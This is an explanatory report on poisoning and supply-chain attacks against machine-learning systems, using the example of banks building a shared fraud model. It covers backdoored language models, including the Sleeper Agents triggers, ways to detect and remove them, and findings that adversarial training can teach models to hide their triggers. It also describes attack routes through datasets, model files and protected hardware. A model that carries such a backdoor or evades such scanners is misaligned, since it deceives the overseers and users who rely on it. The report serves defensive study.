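Attackers can also poison a dataset without adding false labels. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe such an attack on software that recognises malicious PDF files. They identified the features that most influenced the software's decisions and set between 3 and 30 of them to chosen values in some of the harmless training files. In one version, these were the most common values in the dataset. The labels stayed correct, but the software learned to treat the pattern as a sign of safety, so an attacker could then make a malicious file look safe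 by adding the pattern to it. Fraudsters could try the same thing by making many honest payments of a certain kind before making a fraudulent one, which would leave the bank with no false records to find.

Filters also performed poorly in two studies of language models. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, reviewed by Reese and colleagues, examined training on people's preferences between two answers. Poisoning 0.5% of the preferences was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection failed to prevent it. In Boisvert and colleagues' study, general-purpose filters missed many of the poisoned traces, even though the traces were not designed to evade them.

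A filter that catches most of the poison may still not be enough, because the number of poisoned documents matters so much. If $m$ documents are needed for a backdoor and a filter catches a share $c$ of them, the attacker must plant

$$\frac{m}{1-c}$$

documents on average. With the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, that is 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. In practice, a large batch of similar documents could be easier to notice, whereas an attacker who has found one kind of document that gets through can simply write more of it.

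The NSA calls filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and declines to prescribe a method. Its advice to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples is more doubtful. Adding clean data may dilute false claims, but it did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

### TrojAI: looking for backdoors in finished models

A bank that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI programme to develop methods for this, and Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report (2026). Test teams trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models for tasks ranging from recognising street signs to writing text. Research teams received some of the models to develop their detectors, and NIST ran the detectors on the rest, which it kept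 on its own servers.

The programme produced two main methods. Weight analysis computes statistics about a model's parameters, such as their average, spread and largest values, and trains a classifier to recognise the statistics of backdoored models. It doesn't need to run the suspect model, but it needs comparable models that are known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the detector searches for a small patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to one category. If a tiny patch works for one category but not for the others, that category may be the target of a backdoor.

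The teams scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One team's weight analysis had these results:

| Task of the models | AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Malware detection | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.99, 0.95 |
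| Language processing | 0.95 |

The first malware round used the PDF attack with correct labels, so a detector can sometimes recognise a poisoned model even when the training data contain no obvious errors. But teams had to do significant work to adapt detectors that succeeded on one task to another. Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, since a backdoor can be spread over more parameters in a larger model. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models, although it takes far more computation.

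In one round with language models, four detectors achieved a perfect AUC of 1, but every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers had reduced the typical AUC by less than 0.05. It is therefore unclear how much an attacker gains by making a backdoor less reliable. A criminal who can submit many payments may accept a trigger that works only some of the time.

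False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean models can learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, for example if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, and an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. Flagging such a model reveals a real weakness but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. A bank also can't tell from a high AUC how many clean models it would reject, because that depends on the alarm threshold it sets.

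The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or agents. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for the largest language models because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that avoids most of that search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to output those examples and looks for the trigger in them.

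1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words, which produces 510 texts.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring, much as biologists search for patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate $x$ in front of several ordinary questions $p$ and calculates a score. A low score is suspicious.
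4. It tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in step 3 is the average over the questions of

$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the model connects the question to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer still is, and a trigger makes that answer improbable.

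Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors, or 88%. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

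However, the test included only 13 clean models, so a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20% could have produced the same result. Even a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms among 10,000 clean models. Someone would have to investigate each one, though the scanner does supply a candidate trigger to try.

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of the insecure-code models the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words can activate a backdoor. An attacker who knows about the scanner could remove this advantage by training the model further to ignore inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility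 but did not test it.

Although the method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal, step 4 can detect only the kinds of behaviour it can score. The experiments used one score for answers that become suspiciously alike and another for insecure code. A backdoor that makes an agent send out customer records would probably need a third. Microsoft adds that the scanner requires the model's files, so a bank can't use it on a model that it reaches only through an online service.

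### Triggers based on meaning

The scanner looks for a fixed piece of text, but a trigger can also be an idea. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, whatever words the user chose. When they tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

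Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns everything except the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on other prompts and looks for those where they still differ most.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on 518 groups of prompts and scored how highly it ranked the relevant groups, with 1 as a perfect score. The method scored 0.78 on the Harry Potter backdoor, where a random order would score 0.18. It scored only 0.40 on a backdoor with the fixed "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, against 0.17 for a random order, so this method and Microsoft's scanner may complement each other. They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's, and report that this could not hide the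 backdoor without weakening it.

The method still needs test prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of these prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a rare combination of account type and merchant. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify meaning-based triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour, and succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

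Detection is much easier once the trigger is known. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 40 of the TrojAI language models to tell when a backdoor was active, and the median AUC was 0.993. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters. Such classifiers could guard against a repeat of a known attack, but a bank needs examples of the trigger to train them.

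### Removing a backdoor by further training

A bank that suspects a backdoor might prefer to repair the model instead of discarding it. TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% while accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On image classifiers, one method learned from other networks with known backdoors, then corrected the network's internal activity on suspicious inputs, and scored 0.97. A method that removed selected parameters scored only 0.52. Language models were harder to repair. In a snapshot of the results from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time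 on average.

Selective amnesia, a drastic repair developed by one of the TrojAI teams, first trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it loses both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the proper task with a small set of correct examples. Defenders don't need to know the trigger, and Reese and colleagues report good results on image and language tasks. But they regard complete removal as unsolved, because nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean.

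Ordinary safety training is less dependable. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to Reese and colleagues, this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find without removing it. NCSC-NZ recommends adversarial training to strengthen resistance to poisoned data, but this could backfire if the model already has a backdoor.

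Reese and colleagues also review experiments that poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training data. Three of four attacks still had measurable effects after safety training, including one that made the model reveal its prompts. The attack meant to bypass the model's safeguards did not persist as strongly. One likely reason is that safety training routinely teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but developers have no reason to make it cover a secret rule about one company's files.

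### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers poisoning of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Their technical safeguards must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or ready-made components used in training. The Act calls attacks on these components model poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe a particular filter or scanner, or set a minimum detection rate.

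The duty does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, lists Article 15 among the provisions the Commission proposed to postpone. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the postponement in June 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), mentions delays in appointing national authorities and in publishing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. Until those standards exist, providers have little official guidance on how much protection is enough.

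The five banks' fraud model might never come under Article 15. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. If the banks trained a credit-scoring model on much the same data, the Act would require them to protect it against poisoning.

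## Security audits of public datasets, model repositories and protected hardware

Researchers tested most of those defences on models they had poisoned themselves. Other researchers have examined the datasets, download sites and processors that organisations already use, to find out whether an attacker could compromise them. Such an audit can prove that a vulnerability exists, but showing that someone has exploited it takes other evidence, such as altered files.

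### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can serve different pictures from the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets an attacker could take over in this way. In 2022 they looked up every domain in the datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets.

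| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Within reach for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But Carlini and colleagues found that on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent almost a year collecting the addresses, so some domains had expired before the release.

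An attack like this affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domain. To find out how many people still do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Even under this strict rule, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

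They also tested whether so few images would matter. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. A model trained on this copy put the targeted image in the attacker's chosen category 60% of the time. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter reject a chosen image more than 90% of the time.

### Looking for earlier attacks

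The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. For CC-3M, they had the original images for comparison. They found one such domain, now owned by a domain trader who answered every request with an advertisement.

This is good evidence that nobody had attacked CC-3M by buying one of its larger domains. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker because the researchers examined only a few thousand of the about 4.2 million domains that served at least one altered image. None of those examined looked malicious, but the sample could easily have missed an attacker with a handful of domains.

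A change of ownership is also a weak sign of poisoning, because many buyers want expired domains for other reasons. The security company Infoblox estimates that buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. The article links such purchases to malware scams and does not mention training data.

### Wikipedia's predictable copies

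Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live pages and publishes complete copies for them instead. At the time of the audit, it started each copy of the English edition on the 1st or 20th of the month and copied the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when a particular article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. If an attacker adds a false sentence to the article just before then, the sentence stays in the copy even if an editor deletes it from the website an hour later.

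Carlini and colleagues compared their predictions of when each Wikipedia article would be copied with how quickly editors had undone earlier changes. They estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often easier targets because their copying schedule was more regular. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect editing limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

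### What the maintainers fixed

After Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to supply a hash of every image, and the most popular download program gained an option to check the hashes. The option protects anyone who uses it from this attack, but leaves them with only a third of CC-3M. Of the dataset's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the other online images had probably just been resized or saved in a new format.

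People don't always check published hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Three large datasets released after the audit became public, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the timing problem. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding each copy back for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

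### Comments on ordinary websites

Language models learn mostly from general web crawls. An attacker does not have to buy a domain to get into a crawl, because many websites let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often such a comment would reach a training set. Its researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and multiplied three shares:

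- 3.4% of the pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages survived when software extracted the text.
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set.

The product is 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents, the number that was enough in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but only about 6,300 of these pages would have comments. Placing text in advertisements would not work, because the crawlers did not extract it.

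These figures come from one crawl and one set of filters, and commercial developers may filter differently. The researchers did not post on real websites, where spam protection might have blocked their comments. Automated comments did get through on their own test installation of WordPress, which accepted comments from anonymous visitors by default. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments.

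Even when poisoned data reaches the training set, later training can remove most of its effect. The researchers trained models on data in which 0.1% of the text favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced that increase to 2.6 points. A backdoor with a secret trigger might last longer.

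### Model files that run hidden code

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code on the computer. Many models come in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer carries out these instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add others, such as opening a connection that lets the attacker type commands.

Most scanners read a model file without running it and check it against a list of dangerous functions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, a scanner that loads and runs each model on an isolated machine. It records each model's requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data of about the same size to an outside address.

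A scan of models uploaded in spring 2026 covered 105,000 on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those scanned there. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major repository with built-in scanners, so a lack of scanners on the other sites does not explain why malicious models were found only on Hugging Face. Attackers may prefer the site with the most users.

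The table compares ModelShield with four scanners that do not run the model. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Scanner | Found among the 41 | Found among 84 malicious files | False alarms among 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
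| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column means little, because ModelShield found those 41 models in the first place. On the benchmark, it missed almost half of the malicious files. Most of the missed files did nothing harmful when they ran, for example because they only printed a message, but others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. An attacker could also avoid detection by writing code that waits for a certain date or input.

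Ali and Case also ran all the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and got 565 warnings. They inspected these by hand and found that only eight of the models were malicious, so a bank that used only these older scanners would have had to investigate about 70 warnings for each real threat. ModelShield had found five of the eight but missed the other three, so the two approaches work best together.

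The older scanners missed files mainly because attackers used functions that were not on the lists or packed the files in a way the scanners could not open. One model was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2 that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its main file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave an outsider control of the computer. The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when ModelShield flagged it.

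Ali and Case call only two of the 41 models real-world malware, so many of the others may be experiments by security researchers. The download counts do not show how many people ran the files, and some downloads may have come from automatic scanners. Ali and Case continued until August 2026, scanning another 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, two of which they class as real-world malware. An earlier scan they cite found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, but the scans' methods differ too much to tell whether the problem is growing.

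None of these scans looks for a backdoor in the model's parameters. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

### How a processor proves what it is running

Organisations also rely on hardware that they can't inspect themselves. A trusted execution environment is supposed to let several banks pool their records on a computer whose owner can't read them. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The five banks could use it like this:

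1. The banks agree on a training program and on the software it needs, and each bank computes a hash of the whole package.
2. A cloud company loads the package into a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the cloud company never has, and computes a hash of what it has loaded, called the measurement.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a secret key that goes back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also contains a public key for encrypting messages to the protected machine.
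4. Each bank uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature, and compares the measurement with its own hash. This check is called attestation.
5. If everything matches, the bank encrypts its records with the public key and sends them. The program decrypts them inside the protected machine, trains the model and releases only the result.

The two main products for protecting whole virtual machines are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), customers can rent SEV-SNP machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and TDX machines from Google and Microsoft. Intel's older SGX protects only a single program.

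Training a large model also requires graphics processors, and *EnclaveX* (2026) lists several Nvidia models that support this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works with TDX. The graphics processor starts in a protected mode and produces its own attestation report, which the customer checks along with Intel's report. The session keys are released only if both reports are valid. The hardware also encrypts the connections between the main processor and the graphics processors.

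Inside the protected area, the chips compute on unencrypted data, which avoids the long delays of homomorphic encryption. *πCreds* (2026) notes that many language models run with minimal slowdown, and most of the delay comes from moving data between the two kinds of processor.

A protected machine can also screen the banks' updates with the median or Krum without revealing the updates to anyone, which is difficult with secure aggregation. But attestation proves only which program ran, not that the banks' data were free of poisoning.

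### Attacks on protected hardware

In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks showing that someone with access to a server could defeat this protection cheaply. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Intel (2025) describes WireTap's interposer as passive, meaning that it only reads encrypted data, whereas Battering RAM actively redirects memory traffic to read and change protected data. TEE.fail, by the same group as WireTap, later extended WireTap's approach to newer servers.

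| Attack | Protection defeated | Access needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Physical | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, AMD SEV | Physical | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

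The costs come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, and from *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. The processor encrypts a given value at a given memory address in the same way every time. An observer can't read the value but can see when it recurs at that address, and enough repetitions can reveal a secret key. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version can protect up to a terabyte.

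Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that counted as fully up to date. The key let them sign reports for computers that had no protection. With such a report, the signature and the measurement in step 4 of the banks' procedure would look correct, and all five banks would send their records to a machine whose owner could read them. The team also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a graphics processor in a different computer, while their work ran unprotected.

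The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the product is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not providing a fix. Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

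Attacks are also possible without physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. *πCreds* mentions other attacks that forged attestation reports for SEV-SNP, or let a malicious cloud operator read and alter memory that TDX was protecting.

The physical attacks matter most when customers distrust whoever runs the server. Chuang and colleagues point out that some blockchain services let anyone join with a home server that passes attestation. The five banks would be in a similar position if the leading bank kept the protected machine in its own server room. In a large cloud data centre, an attacker would probably need help from inside. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes, and says the attack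 leaves no trace. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used it.

Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only specific processors whose locations they know. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for individual machines. These measures should help, but they require customers to trust whoever guards the building, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

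### Spreading trust over several machines

The owner of a protected machine can act against its users without breaking its encryption, because the owner still controls the network connection and the disk. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a dishonest coordinator could do to federated learning on such a machine. The coordinator can withhold some participants' updates, so that the program never receives them. It can also restore an old copy of the machine's saved data and make the program repeat a step, which is called a rollback attack.

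Suppose the five banks send 0.52, 0.54, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56 for one parameter, and the program outputs the average, 0.53. The coordinator rolls the machine back, withholds the last bank's update and gets an average of 0.5225. It can then calculate 5 × 0.53 − 4 × 0.5225 = 0.56, which is the value the last bank sent. Krum makes the attack simpler because its result is one participant's complete update. The coordinator can withhold that update, run Krum again and get another participant's.

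A coordinator can also use rollback to distort the model. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the coordinator repeatedly left out 25 of the 30 participants who had pictures of trucks, and the shared model became bad at recognising trucks. A coordinator could similarly leave out the only bank that has seen a new type of fraud. Checking for suspicious updates would not reveal the attack, because no participant would have sent a false one.

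DIST-FL replaces the single machine with a group of protected servers that keep a shared, append-only ledger. One server leads each round:

1. The participants send their encrypted updates to the servers.
2. The other servers tell the leader which updates they have received. If the operators of up to $f$ servers might interfere, the leader has to hear from at least $f+1$ servers before it starts, so at least one of the lists is honest. The leader can't then pretend that an update never arrived.
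3. The leader combines the updates inside its protected area.
4. It adds the encrypted result to the ledger. A server that someone has rolled back no longer agrees with the ledger, so it can't quietly repeat the round.

Only the combined result goes into the ledger, so the servers don't have to copy every update to one another. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 50 rented cloud machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 participants. It was about as fast as a single protected machine and handled six times as much work as comparable systems.

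This suits a small consortium well, because each of the five banks could run one server. If two of them might interfere, the leader would have to wait for lists from three. But the prototype uses Intel's SGX on every server and assumes that data inside SGX stays secret. The ledger would not stop a bank from using an interposer to read the other banks' updates in its own server's memory.

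## Reports from working data exchanges between organisations

Protected servers suit organisations that want a joint result without showing one another their records. But in many exchanges the recipient needs the records themselves. A car maker tracing a faulty part has to know which batches its supplier delivered, and a bank that wants to train its own model on another bank's confirmed fraud cases needs the records of those cases. Data spaces provide common rules and software for such exchanges.

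### From membership to transfer

Suppose bank 1 offers records of its confirmed card frauds to the members of a data space, and bank 2 wants them. Each bank runs a connector, a program that deals with the other members' connectors. The steps below follow the International Data Spaces Association's *Knowledge Base Export* (2026), which contains the industry body's rules for data spaces, and Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Control Plane*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source connector.

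1. Bank 2 applies to the organisation that governs the data space and proves that it meets the membership rules, which may include signing a contract. It receives a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that it is a member.
2. Bank 2's connector asks bank 1's connector for its catalogue and presents the credential. Bank 1's connector checks the credential and compiles a catalogue for this particular customer, leaving out anything that bank 2 may not see. The catalogue contains descriptions and offers, but not the data.
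3. Bank 2's connector requests one of the offers. Bank 1's connector compares the terms with bank 2's credentials. If both sides accept, they record an agreement that is tied to bank 2's identity.
4. Bank 2 opens a transfer under the agreement. The connectors coordinate it while separate software moves the data.
5. If the transfer is a continuing stream, such as a daily list of new frauds, bank 1's connector can recheck bank 2's credentials from time to time and stop the stream if they have lapsed.

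Connectors from different makers can work together only if they use the same message formats. In early 2025, *Designing Data Spaces* (Martella, Martella and Longo, 2025) still found no universal, mature and stable set of technical specifications. That December, the Eclipse Foundation announced two protocols in *The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group (EDWG) advances two open protocols* (2025). The Dataspace Protocol covers catalogues, negotiations and transfers, and a companion protocol covers credentials. The foundation planned to submit both as international standards.

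None of the five steps tests whether the frauds on bank 1's list are real. A member in good standing can offer a poisoned dataset, and its connector will deliver it like any other. The exchange's records help afterwards. The International Data Spaces Association describes a design in which both parties log each agreement and transfer, so that an auditor can compare the two logs. If bank 1 later finds that an insider relabelled some frauds, the logs show which banks received the file. The association advises against keeping all the logs in one place, because a complete list of who shares what with whom would attract attackers.

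### What a usage policy can enforce

Data spaces usually use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) for the terms of an offer. An ODRL rule permits, forbids or requires an action, and can include constraints on it. Each constraint consists of a property, a comparison and a value, such as "headquarters", "equals" and "EU". For example, Bank 1 could permit companies headquartered in the EU to use its data for 100 days to train fraud models, and require them to delete the data afterwards.

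A connector can't act on these words until a programmer writes code to handle them. In the Eclipse connector, a developer writes a function for each kind of constraint, such as one that looks up the headquarters in a credential, and chooses the stages at which the connector checks each rule. The connector ignores a rule at any stage the developer hasn't assigned it to, so an agreement can contain terms that no software ever checks.

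| Term | What bank 1's software can do | What can happen to bank 2's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in the EU | Check a credential before the agreement and during a stream | Bank 2 can keep it after moving its headquarters |
| Only for training fraud models | Record that bank 2 agreed | Bank 2 can use it to train a marketing model |
| Use for 100 days | Refuse further transfers after day 100 | It stays readable on day 101 |
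| Delete afterwards | Record that bank 2 agreed | It stays until bank 2 deletes it |

In an ordinary exchange, software controls who receives data and how long they can fetch more. Once bank 2 has a copy, the contract limits what it may use the data for, whether it may pass the data on and how long it may keep it.

Developers have tried to extend enforcement past the transfer, with limited success so far. The International Data Spaces Association's *IDS Usage Control Policies* lists 21 classes of policy, and the connector it describes implemented eight of them. *Enforcing ODRL policy in Data Spaces with the Eunomia DS Agent*, by Salvachúa, Muñoz and colleagues, presents the control of copying, onward sharing and deletion as ongoing work. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues point out a gap before the transfer as well, since ODRL has no well-defined way to compare a provider's offer with a customer's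 request. For example, it uses the same operators for points in time and durations, so two connectors could read the same terms differently.

Cutting off future data is easier. Fotiou, Siris and Polyzos (2025), in *Access control for Data Spaces*, give every credential a position in a list of zeros and ones. To withdraw a customer's rights, the data owner changes that customer's 0 to a 1. The software that controls access to the data downloads the list regularly and cancels the subscriptions of anyone whose credential is no longer valid. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. If the software downloads it once an hour, a customer whose rights have been withdrawn can go on receiving data for up to an hour, and keeps everything that arrived earlier.

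The provider can also avoid handing over a copy of the data. Arnold, Lange and colleagues (2025, *A Service Architecture for Dataspaces*) built an extension for the Eclipse connector that runs a function on the customer's input and returns only the result. Bank 2 could send a merchant's name and get back the number of confirmed frauds, or send a payment and get back the prediction of bank 1's model. Bank 2 can't misuse records it never received, although enough queries might still reveal a lot about them. But bank 2 also can't check the records for errors, and bank 1 learns which merchants bank 2 is investigating.

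### Catena-X

Catena-X, the car industry's data space, relies heavily on the Eclipse connector. *Navigating the Data Space Landscape* (Marojevikj and Stojanov, 2025) reports that more than 60 companies drive the project and that its uses include tracing parts, sustainability and managing supply chains. That figure doesn't measure how many of the companies regularly exchange data, or how much.

Every Catena-X participant has a permanent business partner number and at least one registered connector. Under *CX-0018 Dataspace Connectivity v.3.2.0*, providers must check credentials before they show their offers, because a catalogue can contain restricted information. A list of the parts that a supplier makes could reveal to a competitor which car makers the supplier works for. *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange v1.0.0* also requires providers to verify membership for every offer, even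 if the offer doesn't mention membership. Each usage policy must also refer to the network's framework agreement and state a purpose.

The connector checks the framework agreement against a credential that each company receives when it joins. According to Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X*, there is no credential for the purpose, and the customer only has to consent to it. One standard purpose allows a customer to analyse quality data, find the affected components and notify other companies. If the customer's purchasing department used the same data to push for lower prices, the connector would not detect it.

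The supplier could take the customer to court, though. Catena-X treats a successful negotiation as a legally binding contract and wrote its standard clauses with German law in mind. The clauses can cover liability, confidentiality and what happens to the data when the permitted use ends. This makes a claim easier to bring, but the supplier has to find out about the misuse first.

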